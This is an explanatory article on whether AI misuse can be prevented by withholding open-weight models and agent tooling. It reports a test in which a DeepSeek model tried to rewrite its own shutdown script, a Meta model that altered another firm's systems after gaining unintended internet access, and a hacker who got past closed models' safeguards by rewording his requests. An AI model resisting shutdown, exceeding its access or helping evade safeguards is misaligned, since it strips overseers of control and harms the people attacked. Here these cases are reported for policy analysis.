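# Stopping AI misuse by preventing open release of models and agent tooling, and why many consider it infeasible

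## What it means to release a model or an agent

One proposed way to prevent the misuse of AI is for developers not to publicly release the files that make up dangerous models, or the software that turns those models into agents. Misuse here means deliberate harmful use by a person, such as fraud, hacking or work towards a biological weapon. It doesn't include harm that a system does against its user's wishes. Many people consider the proposal infeasible because nobody can recall a file once strangers have copied it over the internet, and because other developers can rebuild what one developer withholds. The strength of each objection depends on what a developer releases and to whom.

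### Weights

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. During training, a computer processes enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions, so the finished weights hold what the model has learned. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing. Training a leading model, however, costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on which experts from more than 30 countries advised.

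An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users send requests and get answers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without asking permission and can also change it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further. Fine-tuning tends to cost much less than the original training.

Running a large model still takes expensive hardware. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. They fill 810 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each, or 405 gigabytes at one byte each, with some loss of precision. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that even the smaller version needs eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly $25,000 each, so at least $200,000 before the cost of servers. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, says on its Kimi blog that its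 Kimi K3.1 Pro is in the three-trillion-weight class, which is several times larger than Llama 3.1 405B. *Beyond Release* therefore distinguishes a model that is available from one that people can use. The barrier is lower than the price of the chips suggests, because users can rent them by the hour and developers also make small models by distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that it gains much of the other's ability at lower cost. One distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 model runs on a personal computer.

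People often call models with released weights "open source", but Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term for releases that also include the training data and code, so that others can repeat or study the training. Few developers release all of this. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

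Weights also come with a licence, and the terms vary. DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the model. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from firms that sell access to the model and have revenue above $20 million. Meta's licences list forbidden uses. Lambert notes that courts have not yet tested many of these terms. The terms are also unlikely to deter someone planning a crime.

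### Agent tooling

On its own, a model takes in text (or images) and produces text. Agent tooling, also called a scaffold or harness, is the code around the model that lets it plan, use other software, keep notes and act over many steps.

Amazon (2026) introduced its Ergo model with several demonstrations, including an agent that sorted a weekend's worth of customer support email from a single prompt, with no further human input. In such a job, the tooling fetches the messages and passes them to the model, which picks an action, such as looking up an order or marking a complaint as urgent. The tooling carries out the action and returns the result, and this repeats until the inbox is empty. Without the tooling, the same weights could only suggest actions to a clerk who pasted in the messages one at a time.

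Weights and tooling are separate pieces of software, and a harness from one source will often work with a model from another. For this reason, DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, runs competing models inside the same harness, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese-language account of a report by the model-sharing site Hugging Face. To "release an agent" can therefore mean offering a finished agent to customers as a service, publishing the harness alone, or publishing the harness and weights together.

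The tooling also affects how much harm a given model could do. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a five-level scale of autonomy:

- Level 0: the system only responds to prompts.
- Level 1: it uses tools within a single turn, with a person confirming.
- Level 2: it carries out plans of several steps, with human checkpoints.
- Level 3: it works for extended periods with delegated authority over actions in the outside world.
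- Level 4: it can acquire resources, start further agents or change its own deployment.

The same weights can be used at different levels of this scale. A developer may release a model as a level 0 chatbot, and someone else may build it into a level 3 agent the same week. A safety test of the chatbot would not have covered the agent.

### Forms of access

Developers have several options between locking a model away and publishing everything. They may keep a model for internal use only, as Google did with Flamingo, which outsiders could never query. Such models don't appear in public rankings, and the best system at a given moment may be one that nobody outside its developer has used.

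The next level is access for selected partners, such as auditors who test a model before launch or a handful of vetted customers. Some developers widen access in steps, which Bengio and colleagues call staged release. With a public service, anyone with an account can use the model through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send it requests. Some services also allow customers to fine-tune a model that stays on the developer's machines. Structured access is the general term for letting people use a model through a controlled service without giving them its weights.

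Downloadable weights come next, followed by weights released together with training code and data, as in the Olmo models from the research institute Ai2. The step from offering a model as a service to releasing its weights matters most for preventing misuse. Code and data help people understand a model or train another like it, but the weights alone are enough to run the model or retrain it for a harmful purpose.

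One model can pass through several of these forms in quick succession. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) recorded at the time that Moonshot had promised to publish the weights by 4 November, and the company did so. During the twelve days before the weights were published, Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model entirely.

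*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a DeepSeek policy of 3 December 2026 under which a model's weights need their own approval for release, even if the model has been approved for the company's hosted service. DeepSeek will also compare each candidate with the strongest model that people can already download and with leading closed models. This is a way to estimate marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible.

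### The controls a developer loses

A developer that hosts a model can watch how people use it and intervene. Toh and Jain list the ways to do this: monitoring use, limiting its rate, detecting unusual activity, revoking access, updating safeguards (any measures meant to stop harmful use), investigating abuse and shutting the model down. The table compares the main ones with what remains once somebody has downloaded the weights.

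| Control | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can log and scan requests and answers | Lost; requests stay on the user's machine |
| Rate limits | The developer caps use per account | Lost; only the user's hardware sets a limit |
| Account bans | The developer can block a user at any time | Lost; there is no account |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer runs them on all traffic | Lost unless the user chooses to install them |
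| Patches | A fix reaches all users at once | The developer can publish a new version; old copies stay as they were |
| Withdrawal | The developer ends the service | New downloads may stop; existing copies keep working |
| Trained refusals | Part of the weights | Still there at first, but the user can train them away |

A recent test suggests how much the outer layers can matter. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, tested a DeepSeek model in November 2026 and found that it tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. Those guardrails are not included in the released model file. The behaviour was not misuse, and the result concerns one model on one test.

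Of the controls a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights, the ability to withdraw the model is the hardest to replace. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 4 September 2026, and Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* index showed about 410,000 downloads within weeks. Many of those will have been repeat downloads by the same people or by automated systems, but the company still could not have traced all the copies. Bengio and colleagues add that developers who build a downloaded model into their own products inherit its flaws, and that the original developer cannot make them accept a fix.

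Even so, the controls over hosted models are unreliable. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past the safeguards of leading systems at a high rate. Monitoring also requires customers to let the provider see material they may want to keep private. And a closed model stays closed only if nobody steals it. As of December 2025 no such theft had been publicly confirmed, but Bengio and colleagues doubt that AI data centres could hold off the best-resourced attackers.

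A company can control access to a model on its own service but not the use of downloaded copies. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that customers can use Ergo through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, or download it from Hugging Face and run it on their own hardware. Amazon can bar an abusive customer from Bedrock, but the ban achieves little if the customer has the hardware to run Ergo or rents it elsewhere.

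### Who publishes capable models

In December 2026 the strongest open-weight models come mostly from China. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first on 3 December in the comparison in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Z.ai publishes the GLM series, and DeepSeek publishes V4.1-Flash, which it updated in October. Alibaba's Qwen models come in many sizes, and developers have built more than 170,000 derived models on them, according to 凤凰网.

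Two Western companies have recently joined them near the top. Mistral, in Paris, put the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 on Hugging Face in late October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December, and Raschka ranks it first among American open-weight models.

Anthropic keeps its best models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, closed, as OpenAI does with the GPT-6 Astra line and Google does with Gemini 4. The capability lag is the time an open-weight model takes to match a level that a closed one has reached. For Kimi K3.1 Pro it was 64 days on Raschka's measure, counted to the day its weights came out. "Open" and "closed" describe models better than they describe companies. OpenAI published the weights of two smaller models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, and Google gives away its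 Gemma series while selling access to Gemini.

### Building, publishing and obtaining

Proposals to keep dangerous AI from people who would misuse it apply at different stages, and people who argue about "stopping open release" often have different stages in mind.

The earliest point to act is before the system exists. A government or a group of developers could refuse to train models above some level of ability. Toh and Jain complain that the usual debate conflates how capable a system may become with who may have it, and they want a ceiling on capability as well as rules on access. More narrowly, a developer can build the model without a particular skill. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights of K3.1 Pro.

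A developer can decline to publish a model it has built. This is the simplest restriction to carry out, because one organisation holds the file and only has to keep it secure. DeepSeek's separate approval for weights is a restriction of this kind, as a law forbidding publication would be. Such a restriction binds only the developer that adopts it or the developers the law reaches. The developers described above include companies in China, France and the United States, and restraining one leaves the rest free to publish.

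After a model is published, the remaining options are to make it harder to obtain or to use for harm. Hosting sites can delete the files, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual users, though a motivated person can find a copy that somebody else has kept. Governments can also put pressure on chokepoints, which are services or goods that many users depend on and that a government can reach, such as hosting sites, cloud providers or chip suppliers. Cloud and chip companies have some leverage over the largest models because of the hardware those models need, but little over small ones.

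The two standard objections apply at different stages. The first is that nobody can recall a copied file, which is a problem for efforts made after publication and, if anything, a reason to act sooner. The second is that others can rebuild a withheld model. This is a problem for restraint by any one developer, but not for a limit on building that bound every capable developer, if such a limit were possible. Someone who accepts both objections can still favour a ban on building the most capable systems, or can conclude that prevention has failed and that effort should go into defences.

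## The argument that open release cannot be policed

People who think a ban on open release would fail usually give several reasons at once. In its strongest form, their argument runs as follows:

1. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing.
2. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can find and delete every copy.
3. The knowledge, money and hardware needed to build a model of a given ability come within reach of more people each year.
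4. No government has authority over every developer that could build or publish such a model.
5. People who plan serious crimes will ignore a ban.

Therefore a ban would bind mainly people who obey the law, and would do little to prevent misuse.

There is good evidence that some models and tools would still get out under a ban. Whether the ban would prevent misuse anyway depends on the harm and on who would cause it.

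### Evidence for the premises

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, small enough to fit on a pocket-sized external drive. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who helped develop the way companies now train language models, writes in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) that there is no technical way to release a model to only one group, because anyone in the group can pass the files on. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the problem extends to unpublished models, since a government that had deleted a dangerous model might still be unable to prove to a rival that no copy survived. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that misuse of a downloaded copy is also hard to trace.

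As algorithms and chips improve, more developers can build a model with a given ability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls this the access effect. In the paper's example, the biggest spender reaches an ability first. After further improvements, a developer with a moderate budget can reach it too, though by then the biggest spender has moved well past it.

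Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the best systems at the time, from those aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Reaching the frontier stays expensive, while any fixed capability gets cheaper over time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner compared this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

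The claim that no government reaches every developer was already plausible in June 2024, when Howard wrote about the Californian bill SB 1047. Of the three open models he considered strongest, one came from California and two from China. He expected a state law limiting open models to push the work out of the state. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Xu (2026) make the same point about countries, arguing that if the United States limits its own open models, much of the world will adopt Chinese ones. The reporter Tony Peng adds that a US ban would stop only legitimate users. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) replies that opponents of gun laws say the same and that gun laws work anyway.

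### How the argument developed

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an early version of this argument in 2023, in an AI Snake Oil article titled *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They were responding to proposals for nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control that here means limiting how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI. One such proposal would have let only licensed companies build the most advanced models.

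Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection to licensing was that a malicious developer could train a model without a licence. Regulators could require data centres to report large training runs, but training keeps getting cheaper, so they would have to monitor ever smaller runs. The compute needed to train an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed that licensing only the most powerful models might be more workable, but they thought even this would delay misuse by a few years at most.

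Narayanan and Kapoor have since changed the estimate. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, extended the objection to bans on open-weight models and warned that a society relying on nonproliferation would be badly placed if somebody leaked the weights. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the institute in May 2026, put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months. The later essay is more open to short delays. It accepts that restricting access might help in the short run and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, but it objects to treating restriction as the main defence.

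Howard distinguishes between releasing a model, which means giving its weights and code to somebody else, and deploying it, which means running it as part of a working system that takes in requests and affects something outside. Weights on a disk do nothing, so he wants the law to regulate deployed systems rather than the release of models.

He also argues that a duty to prove a model safe before releasing it would amount to a ban, because no developer can guarantee what others will do with the weights. His example is Dolphin, a modified version of Alibaba's Qwen 2. Dolphin's makers fine-tuned Qwen 2 for about 0.03% of the time Alibaba had spent training it. When asked about Taiwan, Qwen 2 repeated the Chinese government's position, while Dolphin called Taiwan a sovereign state whose status is in dispute.

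The distinction is useful for deciding what a hospital or a bank should have to test. It is less useful against a criminal who runs a model at home, because that is also a deployment and the criminal won't report it. Howard concedes that regulation of this kind "can only define legal and illegal behaviors". Controlling the files may still help, even though a model harms nobody until somebody runs it. Governments restrict the sale of some explosive ingredients, which also harm nobody until someone builds a bomb.

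In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, the security columnist Tom Uren (2026) argues that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". In support, he cites a joint call to action that the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) had issued four days earlier, on 22 June 2026. Uren wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

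Uren reads too much into the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' call to action, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). The agencies warn that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack, and that the change will take months rather than years. They tell organisations to install security updates faster, replace unsupported systems, limit who can reach critical ones and rehearse their response to a breach. They don't mention open-weight models or say that restricting access to AI has become impossible. A government can ask for better defences and restrict models at the same time, as the US did that June. Ten days before the statement, its Commerce Department required a licence for foreigners to use Mythos 5 (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

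Uren's best evidence is a case that the security firm OALABS investigated. A single hacker, careless enough to edit his CV on the server he was attacking from, broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, one model flagged a single violation of its rules and the other flagged nine, and he got past these by rewording his requests. The case is evidence that safeguards on hosted models can be weak, which reduces the extra harm an open release would do. Uren claims that the hacker could now do the same with a downloaded Qwen model, which is a reasonable guess, but the case did not test it.

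### Why a leaky ban can still reduce harm

In the same column, Uren discusses police operations against botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, and other criminal services. Many of these services come back. Police disrupted Bumblebee, a program criminals use to install other malware, in May 2024, but it had reappeared by October. Uren compares the operations to mowing a lawn and still thinks they are worthwhile, because criminals have to spend time rebuilding their tools and become warier of one another. He doesn't apply this reasoning to AI models, but a restriction on models could also have value without being permanent or complete.

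The effect of a ban that some people can evade depends on whom it delays. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a withheld model, distil it or find a foreign equivalent. Opportunistic attackers have few ways to get a substitute and mostly use whatever is easy to obtain. Dispersed defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software, may also struggle to find a substitute.

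Commey assumes that members of each group have a constant chance per unit of time, λ, of obtaining an adequate substitute. The probability that a member still has none after a time t is e^(−λt). An open release adds an amount of useful capability q for a member who would otherwise have no substitute by then, and nothing for one who would, so on average it adds q × e^(−λt) per member compared with withholding the model.

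The baseline rates in the model are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. They give the following results:

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Still without one after 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 39% | 15% |
| Dispersed defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 25% |
| Opportunistic attackers (λ close to zero) | Very long | Nearly all | Nearly all |

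These rates are assumptions, not measurements. If sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding a model gives those attackers an advantage. A leaky ban could therefore do more harm than good, which is a stronger objection than saying it would do nothing. Against opportunists, however, the same ban keeps almost all of its effect. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on how much damage each group would do and how much protection the defenders would have provided. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, and finds that each is best under some assumptions.

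The opportunists' row is somewhat doubtful because it depends on nobody else publishing a comparable model. A casual fraudster who can't steal weights from a data centre can still download a rival developer's model from a public website. If only one country bans open release, opportunists may have to wait only until a developer elsewhere catches up and publishes. How much a ban reduces casual misuse therefore depends heavily on how many developers it covers.

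### Harms for which one leak might be enough

Some harms, such as fraud, routine hacking and sexual images made without consent, grow with the number of people who commit them. If a ban deters half of the people who would have used a model for fraud, it probably prevents a good deal of fraud, even though the other half know where to find a copy.

Other harms require only one successful attack. An engineered pandemic is the usual example, and an attack on a national power grid might be another. A leaked copy does no such harm until someone uses it in a successful attack, but people on both sides say a single leak is enough to show either that a ban must be perfect or that it is useless.

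Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people would attempt a catastrophic attack if a suitable model were freely available, and that a ban stops all but ten of them. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the ban barely helps, because at least one of the ten will almost certainly succeed. If the chance is 0.1%, the ban lowers the probability of a catastrophe from about 63% to about 1%. A single leak defeats the ban only when the model makes success likely for nearly anyone who obtains it.

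For biological weapons this doesn't seem to be the case yet. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from text. They see this as a reason to strengthen controls on those later steps, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. But if those controls keep each attacker's chance of success low, the number of attackers matters more, which makes a ban more useful even if it only reduces that number.

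The harm from a leak also depends on who gets the copy. An intelligence agency that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself, so the theft may add only one dangerous user. If someone posts the weights on a file-sharing network, anyone can download and copy them for free, so that leak can undo most of the ban at once.

### Which premises concern publishing and which concern building

Free copying and the impossibility of recall are problems with publishing. They begin only when weights leave the developer's control, through publication or theft.

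As knowledge, money and hardware spread, more people can build their own models, so withholding a model works only for a limited time, which varies by capability. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. A government can find a building with 100,000 chips much more easily than eight chips in a basement. Limits on building frontier models therefore remain more feasible than the general argument implies, but they become less feasible as each capability gets cheaper to build.

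The spread is also partly a result of open release. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2023 that nonproliferation had already failed, partly because several organisations had shared their full code and training methods. Published weights also help, since a developer can fine-tune or distil them instead of starting from nothing. If others can rebuild a model largely because of earlier open releases, it's circular to argue that open release does no harm because they can rebuild it. A government can't withdraw what developers have already published, but stopping new releases might slow the spread.

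No country can now bind all capable developers, which limits government control over both building and publishing models. Of the argument's premises, this is the one politics could change most directly, since a treaty among the few countries that host these developers could come close to binding them all. People who consider such a treaty impossible are making a political forecast. The ease of copying models doesn't support that forecast, because a treaty that stopped the training of dangerous models would leave no dangerous files to copy.

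### Why the same premises lead to opposite conclusions

Barnett accepts nearly all the premises and concludes that governments should stop anyone from training catastrophically dangerous models. Nobody can verify that every copy of a model is gone, and many people would have the hardware to run one, so governments should act before training. A weaker conclusion is that developers may build such models but must never release them.

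Both conclusions also assume that some models would be so dangerous that society could not absorb the harm from even a few uncontrolled copies. Never releasing such models also requires developers to protect the weights from the best-resourced thieves, and it works only as long as no other developer publishes an equivalent. Never building them requires governments to agree on a limit and check that their rivals keep to it. Barnett thinks that this is feasible while most AI chips are in relatively few large data centres, but that the opportunity may not last.

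Toner has the same worries but favors preparation. She sets out the case for strict nonproliferation in five steps: AI is improving at coding and science; this could make massively harmful attacks much easier; enough people would attempt them; society can't yet reliably stop them, and even one could be catastrophic; therefore the only solution is to keep the models from spreading. She accepts the first four steps but rejects the last because she expects a serious attempt at indefinite restriction to be ineffective and damaging to freedom. She is nearly as critical of open-source advocates who stop after showing that restriction would fail, since the danger remains.

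She proposes instead treating the time between a capability's first appearance and its general availability as an "adaptation buffer", when governments and companies can prepare for what they know attackers will soon be able to do. For example, they can help the operators of power and water systems improve their security, or stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic. She supports limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer, including the current practice of keeping the newest models private.

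The case for preparation assumes that defences can be put in place quickly enough. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), open release can help defenders, but it lowers overall risk only if defences improve and spread faster than the models do and faster than attackers get access to the models. For a rough calculation using Commey's model, suppose that selected defenders get early access to an AI model and need six months on average to put protections in place, while sophisticated attackers find substitutes at the baseline rate. A given defender then has about a 64% chance of finishing before both the attackers and the public release if the release comes a year after early access begins, and about a 26% chance if it comes after only two months.

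Even with her plan, Toner doesn't "particularly like our chances" if AI advances so quickly that several new threats arrive within a few years. She also doesn't offer the plan as an answer to AI systems that escape human control, a danger people have no experience adapting to. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation partly because they expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did. But they grant that to people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, nonproliferation would look like an appealing option, "possibly even a necessary one". In their later essay, they add that the preparation they favor requires many public bodies to act together and spend money, which they don't think the US federal government is good at.

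Toner also suspects that some of the disagreement is a misunderstanding. When she presses people who call for nonproliferation, she often finds that they worry at least as much about AI takeover as about misuse. They expect progress to be so fast that restrictions would matter only briefly, and the measures they want include delaying open releases of new capabilities by a year or two. Toner could support such a delay, and evidence that a permanent ban would leak has little bearing on it.

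## The case for restricting dangerous releases anyway

Many laws reduce a harm without ending it. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks a law against dangerous AI models could do the same. He calls a general ban on open-weight models "a terrible idea", but he wants the US government to assess capable models, open and closed, and outlaw the ones that fail.

MacCarthy's best-known comparison, to gun laws, is not a close match, because somebody has to manufacture and carry each gun. He also mentions copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images, which are closer because they involve files that anyone can copy for free. Pirated files and abuse images still circulate, but the law makes it risky for ordinary businesses to host them. MacCarthy expects outlawed models to end up on the dark web, where criminals trade stolen card numbers and drugs, and he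 expects most companies and users to stay away from them.

He writes that people who wanted an outlawed model would have to get it from a site like Hugging Face or run it on servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. This overlooks that people can pass copies to one another. His argument is more accurate for very large models and for people who won't go to much trouble, the group that a ban some people can evade affects most in Commey's model.

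MacCarthy thinks the real enforcement problem is developers, data centres and customers outside US jurisdiction. One remedy he proposes is to allow models into the American market only if they comply with US safety rules, wherever they come from. A foreign developer that refused would lose American customers for its hosted service, but it could still publish the weights from its own country. He therefore also wants an agreement with China. The two governments already cooperate against child abuse networks and online scam centres, and he thinks they could also cooperate on a few narrow AI risks while still arguing about trade.

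The voluntary review that the US government set up in 2026 appears to leave out open-weight models. That would exempt the Chinese releases that most worry US officials, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. MacCarthy thinks the exemption wastes bargaining power and makes little sense even for American models. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 gained internet access because of a testing company's mistake and altered another firm's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that version should need less testing.

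### Amodei's position

Reports emerged in July 2026 that US officials might bar American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies signed a letter defending open weights, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Anthropic published a reply from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

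Amodei thought the ban under discussion would restrict legitimate US businesses, which are unlikely to be the ones planning cyberattacks or biological attacks. An American bank would have to stop using Qwen to answer customers' questions, while a criminal with a copy of the same model could keep using it. The ban would also do nothing about his main worry, which is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the US has and use them for military dominance or repression. A government could train such a model in secret and give it only to its army and security services, whether or not Chinese companies publish other models.

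He does think open weights may carry a higher risk of misuse, because of the controls a developer loses by publishing them. He asked for three measures:

- **Chip controls.** The US should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling. This is mainly aimed at rival governments, but it would also make it harder to train models beyond the reach of US law.
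- **Action against distillation.** Governments should deter companies from copying the abilities of leading models on an industrial scale. Amodei says this copying can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the US frontier.
- **Mandatory testing.** All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

Of the three, testing bears most directly on misuse. Amodei wants to use test results to settle whether open models are more dangerous, but he doubts the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology, a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. He adds that testing would have to be global to work, and that China might agree to it because AI-made biological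 weapons threaten China too.

Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it sells access to closed models, and the first two measures would hold back some of its competitors. But Amodei rejected a ban on use that he said would protect US AI companies from competition. His statement doesn't specify what should happen to a model that fails the tests. If a government could then stop the release, mandatory testing would amount to a ban on publishing some models, based on their capabilities.

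### How a rule based on capability would work

Proposals of this kind go back at least to 2023. In May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license work on models above a certain level of capability. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body whose conditions would include testing before deployment. Congress did not enact a licensing scheme. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about ever smaller training runs applies to such licences. Several later proposals let developers train without permission and put the main check before release.

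The first step is to decide which models to test. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for developers whose models take more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These criteria would exempt universities and start-ups, but they would also exempt a small company that published a very capable model. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. That threshold would track the danger more closely, but a regulator can't tell whether a model exceeds it without some testing, so many more developers would need at least a quick check.

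Anthropic lists four risks to test for: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An open-weight model needs harder tests than a hosted one, because users can change it. Concordia AI and Z.ai's *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls for measuring what a well-resourced user could make the model do by fine-tuning it, and comparing that with what existing models and tools already allow.

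According to *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the American developer Thinking Machines trained versions of its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small that would comply with harmful requests, then tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These versions did no better than comparable open models. Four outside organisations also tested the models before release, and Thinking Machines concluded that publishing them was unlikely to add material risk.

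At present each developer sets its own threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, give the example of gpt-oss, which OpenAI delayed in July 2025 for more safety testing. OpenAI fine-tuned it for malicious tasks, decided it was no more dangerous than existing models, and published it. Within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. The same three researchers, who work at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, had already proposed a tiered system of release in *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). They want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and test methods with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure.

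Concordia AI and Z.ai argue for stricter thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones. A provider that hosts a model can still intervene if it proves more capable than expected. With an open model, a single skilled team can remove the safeguards and repost the modified model for everyone else. Their framework also accounts for society's defences, so a model might be acceptable where DNA suppliers screen orders and unacceptable where they don't. But people can download an open model anywhere, so the threshold arguably has to suit the least prepared country. Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend an overall judgement and don't specify how much lower the threshold for open models should be.

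The last step is what follows from the result. The framework sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone fine-tunes the model for harm | Publishes them, with documentation |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further precautions | Releases them in stages, limits them to approved users, or offers only a hosted service for the time being |
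| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends or postpones release until a new evaluation |

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then to other users through the API, and finally as published weights. Özcan and colleagues suggest that for some models only approved researchers should be able to download the weights, much as the UK Biobank, a large medical database, shares its data only with approved researchers. Howard's warning applies here, since any of those researchers could pass the weights on. Özcan and colleagues also suggest a sandbox in which researchers can experiment with a model without holding its weights, which avoids this problem but rules out some kinds of research.

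If no tier is safe enough, Özcan and colleagues say that the developer must not release the model. A voluntary framework can't force a developer to comply, so the remaining question is who could. In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic was showing to lawmakers. As described in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), it would work as follows:

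1. Independent evaluators, registered with the US Commerce Department, assess a developer and its frontier models.
2. They look for models that could cause at least $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure about 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control.
3. If they find such a risk, they report it to the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
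4. The department presents the evidence to a federal judge, who decides whether to stop the release.

OpenAI's June 2026 plan is weaker on this point. It doesn't let the evaluator block deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Having a judge decide protects developers from arbitrary orders, but it takes time, and for an open-weight model the ruling has to come before publication.

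### Developers abroad

A US rule on its own would leave Chinese developers free to publish. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web software project Drupal and supports open weights, proposes a test that accounts for this objection in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). He would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that publishing the model would make mass-casualty or similar harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce that danger. A ban that merely moved the download to another country would fail this test. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was dangerous enough, though he expected that one eventually would be.

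By this test, blocking a release is most useful when the model is well ahead of anything else people can download, because attackers then have no good substitute. Such cases would be rare, but they would include the first dangerously capable open-weight model. A US rule would cover that model only if an American developer built it.

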